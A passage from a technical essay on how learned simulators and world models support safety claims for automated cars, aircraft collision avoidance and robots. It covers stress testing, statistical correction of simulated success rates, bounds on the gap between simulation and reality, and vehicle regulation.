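Each evaluation of *d* needs a run on the real system, so the method uses a Gaussian process to choose each run. It fits the process to the distances measured so far, which gives a predicted distance $\mu(p)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(p)$ for every untried task $p$. The next run uses the task with the highest value of $\mu(p)+\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(p)$, where a larger $\beta$ favours tasks whose distances are more uncertain. The tester runs the controller on both the model and the real system, adds the new distance to the data, and repeats.

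The main example is a pendulum that a motor must hold at a chosen angle, with a simple linear model learned from data. A second simulation stood in for the real system. The linear model predicted badly under arbitrary motor commands, but under its own controller its final angles differed from the second simulation's by at most 0.3 radians. The search came within 1% of this maximum after three samples, while random sampling was still 2.5% off after 60. The search also found the worst target angle and showed that the model needed more data from positions near the horizontal.

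For collision testing, a natural choice of *d* is the difference between the smallest gaps in the real and simulated runs. A limit on that difference removes the average-error term from the earlier bound on the collision probability.

However, the proof that the search finds the maximum assumes that the distance varies with the task as the Gaussian process prior describes, which rules out an isolated spike in an otherwise flat function. The proof guarantees that the true maximum is within some margin of the largest distance found, but this margin shrinks slowly. Halving it takes about ten times as many runs with one task parameter, and about $2^{90}$ times as many with the 11 parameters of another example, a car that follows a winding path. The search still worked better than random sampling in that example, but the theorem gives no usable guarantee there. When chance affects the runs, the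 method bounds only the *expected* distance, so the distance in a single run can exceed the bound.

### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing turns the search on the system under test. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure,

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to a failure at time } T.$$

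A reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances. It receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at each step and a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure. If the run ends safely, it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failure. Suppose a drone crashes after either one five-standard-deviation gust or five one-standard-deviation gusts. Relative to calm air, the log-densities are −12.5 and −2.5, so the series of small gusts is about 22,000 times as probable and gets the higher reward.

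The testers applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system, which they had only as a compiled program with a hidden internal memory. They let the agent choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step, so the same list of seeds always reproduced the same run. The search started from 100 dangerous two-aircraft encounters and found near mid-air collisions in 18 of them. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain simulation found none. The 18% is the search's success rate, not an estimate of the failure probability.

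Some of these collisions depended on unusual flying, and in a few, one aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think such behaviour is even rarer than their model predicts, partly because the simulator leaves out the traffic alerts that warn pilots beforehand. The search also found a real fault in encounters between three aircraft. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so none gained vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

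A search for failures finds the model's errors because they can be the easiest route to a failure. Similarly, Eysenbach and colleagues note that a controller trained in a learned model may steer toward the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. Suppose one state in 10,000 has a false transition that leads straight to a collision. Plain simulation reaches such a state in about 1% of 100-step runs, while a search rewarded for collisions may end there every time. The earlier encounter model likely has false transitions that a search could exploit, since its pseudocounts allow jumps from a steep climb to a steep descent at high altitude that do not appear in the radar data.

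Many searches also settle on a single kind of failure. If a false transition in the learned model causes that failure, the search can miss every real fault. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) instead samples from the whole distribution of failures in the model. It starts several sampling chains from different disturbances, because a single chain can get stuck in one kind of failure.

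### Telling model errors from real faults

The best check on a simulated failure is to replay it on the real system, with the same starting state and disturbances. Google DeepMind's team did this for its robot arm by rebuilding the dangerous scenes with props. If the real system fails too, the fault is real. If it does not, the tester can look for where the real and simulated paths separate, which locates the error in the model, and add the replay to the training data. One safe replay proves little when chance is involved. If the real system fails 30% of the time under the same disturbances, five replays will all be safe 17% of the time.

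Replay shows how the real system responds to a disturbance, but not whether the disturbance would occur. To judge that, testers can set plausibility limits, such as the strongest braking that tyres allow or the highest recorded turn rate. Physical limits are safe to enforce, but recorded limits are better used to flag a run for review, because a strict cut-off would also remove real behaviour that is missing from the data.

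When replay is too dangerous, as with aircraft, the tester can run the same disturbances through several models. A failure that appears in only one model is suspect. A variant of Lee and colleagues' method runs two simulators in parallel to find encounters in which ACAS X fails and the older TCAS does not. A tester could similarly pair one controller with two traffic models to find runs on which the models disagree. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence, because they may share a fault.

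None of these checks can reveal failures that the simulator doesn't predict, because they all start from a simulated failure. To find them, the tester has to run the real system in conditions where the simulator predicts success. If 1% of those predictions are wrong, the tester needs about 300 real trials for a 95% chance of observing at least one failure.

### Correcting a simulated success rate

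Real trials in randomly chosen conditions can also correct the simulator's average. *Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few true measurements. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots under the name SureSim. The tester runs *n* conditions both in reality, with scores $Y_i$, and in simulation, with scores $f_i$, and simulates *N* further conditions. In its simplest form the estimate is

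$$\hat\mu = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

Suppose the policy succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds 91 times in simulation and 85 times in reality, which is six percentage points lower, so the corrected estimate is 90% − 6% = 84%.

The width of the interval depends on how often the pairs disagree. Say that eight trials succeed only in simulation and two only in reality. The variance of the difference is then 0.10 − 0.06², or 0.096, and the variance of the estimate is

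$$\frac{0.096}{100}+\frac{0.09}{2000} \approx 0.0010,$$

which gives an approximate 95% interval from 78% to 90%. The 100 real trials alone would give 78% to 92%. To match the narrower interval without a simulator, the tester would need about 126 real trials, so the simulator saves about a fifth of them.

With 20 disagreements instead of ten and the same six-point difference, the variance of the difference would be 0.196, more than the 0.128 of the real results alone, so using the simulator would widen the interval. When real and simulated scores have the same variance, the simulator helps only if their correlation is above one half, and even then only with enough extra simulations. A constant error does no harm because the correction removes it, so a simulator whose scores are always 0.1 too high is better for this purpose than one that is right on average but wrong about individual trials.

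Badithela and colleagues use intervals that hold for any number of trials if the scores have known limits. They took a robot arm that had learned to pick up a tomato and tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. To reach that width, the method needed over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone. For a second, general-purpose policy, it needed over 20% fewer. The correlations between real and simulated scores were 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for the second.

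The case in which simulation did not help also came from the second policy. Its trials began from four positions, one much harder than the rest. Without the hard position, the correlation fell from 0.59 to about −0.05, and no variant of SureSim did better than real trials alone. The simulator distinguished the hard position from the easy ones, but it did not predict which objects would be difficult at the easy positions.

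The guarantee requires the additional simulated conditions to come from the same distribution as the real ones. No large collection of real objects with matching digital copies exists, so the researchers took the extra objects from online libraries and removed the kinds that had no real counterpart. If the library objects were easier to grasp and raised the success rate by five percentage points, the estimate would be about five points too high, and the paired trials could not correct the error.

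Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, remove the need for pairs. For each candidate value $\mu$ of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against that value before every real trial. After a result *y* between 0 and 1, the wealth changes to

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,\big[1+\lambda_t\,(y_t-\mu)\big],$$

where the stake $\lambda_t$ may depend on anything known before the trial. If $\mu$ is correct, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The 95% interval therefore keeps every value whose gambler has stayed below 20. A bank of simulators only sets the stakes, with more weight on those that have predicted the real results well. Bad simulators make the interval wider but cannot make it invalid. Chen and Weng report intervals about 52% narrower on average than those of older methods,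 and 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer.

### Why correction cannot certify very rare failures

The betting formula also shows a limit of such methods. Let *y* be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and suppose that *n* real trials produce no failure. The gambler's wealth must not go negative if a failure occurs, so each safe trial can multiply it by at most $1/(1-\mu)$. After *n* trials it is at most $(1-\mu)^{-n}$, which reaches 20 only if $\mu$ is at least about 3/*n*. This is the same limit as without a simulator. With 60 trials, the method cannot rule out a failure probability of 4.8%, however good the simulators are.

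Paired trials have the same weakness, because

$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{real failure but simulated success}).$$

More simulation can make the estimate of the first term as precise as the tester likes, but only real trials provide evidence about the second. If 1,000 paired trials show no disagreement, the second term could still be 0.3%, which is 300 times a target of 1 in 100,000. Showing that it is no higher than the target would take about 300,000 paired trials, which would be enough to support the claim without a simulator. Running real trials where the simulator predicts danger is a good way to find false alarms, but it misses hidden failures, which occur where the simulator predicts no danger.

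### Bounds on the gap between simulation and reality

Some methods bound the error of each run instead of correcting an average. Conformal prediction does this without assuming any shape for the distribution of errors. The tester does *n* paired runs and gives each a score, such as the difference between the smallest real and simulated gaps. If *q* is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score, the score of a new run is at most *q* with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This holds if the order of the runs carries no information, because the new score is then equally likely to take any place among the *n* + 1.

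With 99 runs and $\alpha$ = 5%, *q* is the 95th smallest score. If it is half a metre, then

$$P(G_{\text{real}}\le 0) \;\le\; P(G_{\text{model}}\le 0.5\text{ m}) + 0.05,$$

where *G* is the smallest gap in a run. Even if no simulated car ever comes within half a metre of another, the bound on the collision probability is 5%. Reducing $\alpha$ to 1 in 100,000 takes at least 99,999 paired runs, because with fewer the formula asks for a position beyond the end of the list.

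The time steps within a run depend on one another, so each score must describe a whole run. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) takes this approach, but draws its runs from a stochastic simulator instead of recorded data. The resulting bound holds for the simulator, and extending it to the real robot requires a separate bound on the gap between the two.

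*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measures the gap between the simulator and the real system for *N* randomly drawn starting states and control inputs, and keeps the largest value found. With confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$, the gap for a further draw exceeds that value with probability at most $\varepsilon$. 95% confidence requires 59 draws for $\varepsilon$ = 5% and about 300,000 for $\varepsilon$ = 1 in 100,000.

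If the simulator is accurate in most states and poor in a few, a single bound on the gap is too loose for most of them. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) therefore uses a bound that varies with the state and the control input, and that holds over the whole state space with a stated probability. The bound can cover states between the sampled ones if there is a limit on how quickly the dynamics change with the state. Contact breaks such limits, because a centimetre's difference in position can determine whether two objects touch. The bound also applies only to the simulator's average prediction, so it doesn't show whether the random variation around that average is realistic.

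All the sampled bounds hold only for new runs from the same distribution as the measured ones, so runs with a human driver do not support a claim about an automated car. As with test mileage, runs from before a software update count only if the tester can show that the update did not change the gap.

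## Safety claims that rest on learned models

A simulation shows how often the system under test fails in the model, whereas a safety claim is about how often it will fail in use. Let $P_{\text{use}}$ be the failure probability in service, and $P_{\text{then}}$ the probability that the same system would have had in the world as it was when engineers recorded the data. If $P_{\text{model}}$ is the probability under the learned model and $\hat P$ the estimate from a finite number of runs, then

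$$P_{\text{use}}-\hat P=(P_{\text{use}}-P_{\text{then}})+(P_{\text{then}}-P_{\text{model}})+(P_{\text{model}}-\hat P).$$

More runs shrink only the last difference. $P_{\text{model}}$ is close to $P_{\text{then}}$ only if the model covers the situations that the system will meet and is accurate in the dangerous ones. $P_{\text{then}}$ is close to $P_{\text{use}}$ only if the world stays as it was, including how people behave around the new system. The evidence for the model must also be independent of the data and choices that shaped the system under test.

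### Missing situations and missing crashes

The National Research Council concludes that simply calling a model "validated" is unjustified. A validation claim should specify the quantity being predicted, the accuracy and the domain of applicability. Its example is a model of falling balls, fitted to drops of a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball from up to 60 metres, and then used to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres. The softball's size and density lie between those of the other balls, which is some reason to trust the prediction. But its surface is different, and none of the other balls fell that far. How much to widen the error bars to account for these differences is an open question. A tester who simulates an automated car at junctions where only people have driven faces the same difficulty.

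Suppose one trip in 1,000 includes something the model cannot generate, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, and the car fails on 1% of those trips. These failures add 1 in 100,000 to the probability of failure per trip, but they never occur in simulation.

Crashes are the hardest data to get, and some methods deliberately exclude them. In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) start from a worst-case analysis in which the other driver may steer or brake in any physically possible way. This assumption is so cautious that an automated car could hardly overtake anyone. They therefore learn from recordings which actions drivers use to avoid a collision, and compute which of the car's actions are safe if other drivers take only those actions. The recordings contain only safe interactions, and the method assumes that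 reasonable drivers never get into a situation where they cannot avoid a crash.

That may be a fair way to judge who is responsible for a close call, but a failure probability based on it would leave out the drivers who matter most. About three in ten American road deaths involve a drunk driver, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and a drunk driver who takes a bend too fast violates the assumption.

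### Traffic that changes after the recordings

In 2020 Americans drove about 11% fewer miles than in 2019, but about 7% more people died on the roads, by NHTSA's count. Deaths per mile rose by a fifth, partly because more people were speeding on emptier roads. A traffic model fitted to 2019 recordings could have passed every test on held-out days from that year and still have been wrong by the summer of 2020.

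The system can also cause the change. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to argue that pedestrians will step out more freely in front of cars that they know will stop. If they step out ten times as often as they do in front of human drivers, and the car fails to stop in the same small share of cases as in the simulation, it will hit ten times as many people as predicted.

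New recordings made around the deployed car help, but each new version of the car may change behaviour again. Suppose that *z* pedestrians step out per 10,000 passing cars, and that a car which expects more of them drives more cautiously and so encourages more:

$$z_{n+1} = 1 + 0.8\,z_n.$$

The value of *z* is 1 among human drivers, 1.8 for the first automated version and 2.44 for the next, and it eventually converges to 5. A tester who corrects the model only once, after the first release, is still far from the final value. If the factor were 1 or more, the series would never converge. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) proves a general result of this kind, that repeated retraining converges if behaviour responds weakly enough to the deployed model.

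### Shared data and repeated tuning

Suppose a driving system mishandles 1% of hazardous situations, and the simulator misrepresents 1% of them in a way that would hide a fault. If the errors are independent, one situation in 10,000 contains a fault that the test misses. If both come from the same gap in the same recordings, the share could be as high as one in 100. For example, if the company's labelling software never recognised people in wheelchairs, the car would not learn to expect them and the simulated streets would not contain any. Having a separate team build the simulator does not help if both teams use the same labels.

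Tuning can undermine independence even when everyone is honest. Suppose a million simulated runs contain 100 failures, but 60 of them are false because a simulated driver did something absurd. The model also wrongly counts 60 real failures as successes, so the errors cancel and the total of 100 is correct. Engineers then investigate the failures and fix the 60 false ones, but nobody checks the successes. The estimate falls to 40, less than half the true number, although every correction was justified.

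Choosing among models has a similar effect. If 20 equally defensible traffic models give failure probabilities that typically differ from the true value by a factor of about three in either direction, the lowest will be about a ninth of the true value. A developer who keeps adjusting the model until the system passes is in effect choosing the lowest. To prevent this, the tester can fix the model and the pass mark before running the system, and withhold some recordings from anyone who builds the model or the system.

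### What regulators require of simulation evidence

The most detailed requirements for cars are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its Annex III covers the credibility of simulation. An authority judges the simulator by its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose, mostly from a "simulation handbook" that the manufacturer writes. The outcome is the range of conditions in which simulation results may support the approval.

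The manufacturer has to test the simulator in scenarios that cover as much of the car's intended operating conditions as possible, and state the limits of each parameter. It chooses the accuracy measures and the pass mark itself, and has to justify them. Part 4 sets no numerical standard, though the authority may run its own physical tests.

The requirements for uncertainty are more demanding. The manufacturer must estimate the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, carry this uncertainty through to the results, and add safety margins to match. It must also try to separate uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge and, where possible, compare different ways of modelling the same thing. Testing a planner in several kinds of traffic could provide such a comparison.

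The regulation relies on reporting for changes after release. The manufacturer must notify authorities of serious crashes without delay and show every year that the car's record is consistent with the safety assessed before it went on sale. This yearly comparison checks the simulation directly, but only for events common enough to show up in a year.

Independence gets less attention. The manufacturer has to document its data and keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence for the approval, so an assessor could trace some of the tuning. But Part 4 does not require the simulator's data to be separate from the data used to train the car, or forbid adjusting the simulator after a bad result.

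As adopted in 2022, Part 4 does not mention machine learning. Its general terms cover learned models, since it defines a parameter as a value that engineers infer from real data, but some of its methods suit them badly. The manufacturer has to find the most critical parameters, for instance by changing them slightly and observing the effect. This works for a brake coefficient, but changing any one of a network's million weights has almost no effect. Changing many together can have a large effect. Lambert and colleagues altered about 1% of a model's parameters and almost halved the controller's reward.

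WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted the newer United Nations rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two versions because countries belong to two treaties. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 takes effect only as each country puts it into national law, the process that NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent them the draft on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot be in force before the end of January 2027.

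The draft global regulation requires an automated car to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The manufacturer must support this claim with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The law firm Sidley's summary of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), explains that manufacturers and authorities must understand a simulator well enough to rely on its results and know their limits.

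An assessor then runs confirmatory tests. *ADS* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs' independent index of regulatory documents, reports that in April 2026 the European Commission proposed wording that would allow these tests to be simulations, as long as they stay within the simulator's scope. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, a simulated test can expose a badly chosen set of scenarios but will repeat every error in the model.

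Work on AI has only begun. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN group consider rules for cars in which one network does all the driving. Japan's concerns include decisions that engineers cannot explain or reproduce. The Netherlands proposed regulating AI through the manufacturer's management processes, including how it handles data and model changes, without special AI tests for each product. GlobalAutoRegs lists a UN reference document on AI for June 2027 and reports that the levels of credibility and the safety margins for virtual testing are still unsettled. These proposals are mainly about AI in the vehicle, but a learned traffic model is just as hard to explain.

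NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations*, NASA-STD-7009, dates from 2008 and applies to models of any kind. It rates a simulation from 0 to 4 on several factors, such as the origin of its data, its uncertainty and its agreement with reality. Under the 2016 revision, a model gets the top rating for agreement with reality only if its results match the real system over the system's full range of operation, in its real environment. A simulation of a car that has not yet been released cannot meet this requirement. The standard has no separate factor for learned models. It also sets no general pass mark, so those responsible for a project decide which ratings are good enough. The committees that approve aircraft collision avoidance systems make similar judgements.

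### Simulation in Waymo's safety case

Waymo describes the structure of its safety case in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and co-authors, 2023). The company combines simulation with hazard analysis, closed-track tests and supervised driving on public roads. The case must also justify the pass marks and the methods behind each result.

Even Waymo's road results have depended heavily on simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports 47 collisions and minor contacts over 6.1 million miles in Arizona. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 occurred in simulations of what would have followed if the safety driver had not taken over. Each simulated outcome depends on assumptions about what the car and the other road user would have done next. If the simulated road users were too good at avoiding contact and the true number of these simulated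 events was 58 instead of 29, the total rate would be 62% higher.

Scanlon and co-authors (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, address the lack of crash data more directly. They reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of a human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is good evidence about the kinds of crash that human drivers have, but it cannot reveal new kinds that only an automated car would cause.

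Simulation matters most before release, when the release decision depends on it. Afterwards, road data can replace it as evidence about injury crashes, but not yet about fatal ones.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

A more ambitious proposal is to base a formal guarantee on the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes three components: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The proposal is intended for AI systems far more capable than a car's controller, for which Dalrymple et al. consider ordinary testing inadequate.

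"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much confidence they deserve. Learned black-box simulators are near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. By this standard, nearly all traffic models and video generators in current use would support only weak guarantees.

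Bengio and co-authors (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, avoid relying on a single model. They keep a posterior over many theories of the world, and judge an action by theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. A simplified version of their bound follows from the betting argument behind Chen and Weng's intervals. Let $w_0$ be the prior probability of the true theory and $w_t$ its posterior probability after *t* observations. The ratio $w_0/w_t$ starts at 1 and does not grow on average if the data really come from that theory, because

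$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{w_{t+1}}\right] = \sum_y p_*(y)\,\frac{\sum_i w_t(i)\,p_i(y)}{w_t\,p_*(y)} \le \frac{1}{w_t},$$

where $p_*$ is the true theory's prediction and $p_i$ that of theory *i*. Like the gambler's wealth, the ratio therefore has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory always keeps a posterior above $\delta w_0$, so

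$$P_*(\text{harm}) \le \max_{i:\; w_t(i)\,\ge\,\delta w_0} P_i(\text{harm}).$$

This holds at every moment, even if the AI's own actions determine which data arrive.

In the braking example, three theories could start out equally probable: the driver in front never brakes hard, does so once in 10,000 seconds on average, or does so once in 1,000. After 2,000 seconds with no hard braking, their posterior probabilities are 51%, 42% and 7%. With $\delta$ = 5%, the threshold is 1.7%, so all three remain. If the following car crashes in a tenth of the runs with hard braking, the bound on the probability of a crash in one minute is 0.58%, about nine times the posterior average. After roughly an hour without hard braking, the theory with the most frequent hard braking falls below the threshold, and the bound drops to 0.06%.

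The bound requires the true theory to be on the list. It fails in the earlier example of mixed drivers, where one in five drivers often brakes hard but all the data came from a single driver who never does. The true failure probability for a random driver is 0.91%, which is above the first bound and fifteen times the second. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but it lowers $w_0$. With a million equally probable theories, the threshold is 5 in 100 million, so pessimistic theories remain under consideration for much longer and a guardrail based on them would block many harmless actions.

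### Whether anyone can model an open world

Critics doubt that adequate world models are possible outside closed settings. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world, and that nobody has good enough models or detailed enough data on starting conditions for the dangers that matter most. Some of the doubts come from within the field. Seshia, who later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wrote *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022) with Sadigh and Sastry. It lists modelling the environment among the main obstacles because engineers may not even know all the relevant variables.

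The best reply is that a world model does not have to predict what will happen. It only has to include it among the possibilities. Take two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, and suppose the automated car behind reacts within one second and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the car in front never brakes harder than 8, the follower can avoid hitting it by keeping a gap of

$$20 + \frac{20^2}{2\times 6} - \frac{20^2}{2\times 8} \approx 28 \text{ metres}.$$

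This is a simplified form of a rule from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). The rule doesn't use a probability of braking, so the missing data on hard braking don't affect it. But if the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops at once, the follower needs 53 metres. An engineer can include that case too, but the car will then leave a large gap that other drivers will keep filling. In open environments, most such guarantees involve this choice between an assumption that sometimes fails and a system too cautious to be useful.

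Dalrymple and co-authors also suggest monitoring the system in use and switching to a safe fallback when observations contradict the world model. This works well for gradual changes, such as worn brakes, but the switch comes too late if the first contradictory observation is the hazard itself, such as a lorry the model did not predict.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would generate theories of the world and answer questions with calibrated uncertainty, and could act as a guardrail for other systems. This is a research plan, and nobody has yet shown that a posterior over theories of an open world can be computed accurately enough. Other researchers work on narrower problems and measure the model's error instead of assuming it is negligible. For example, the simulation-gap functions of 2026 bound the difference between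 a simulator and a real machine in each state. These bounds make a guarantee more credible, but they make real trials necessary again.

I think the strongest practical argument for explicit assumptions is that engineers can sometimes check them without the system under test. By the rule of three, if about 5,000 hours of recordings contain no braking harder than 8 metres per second squared, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that such braking happens in at most one minute in 100,000, assuming the minutes are independent. The recordings can be of any cars, but the recorded drivers must behave as drivers will in front of an automated car, where some may brake hard on purpose to see whether it stops.
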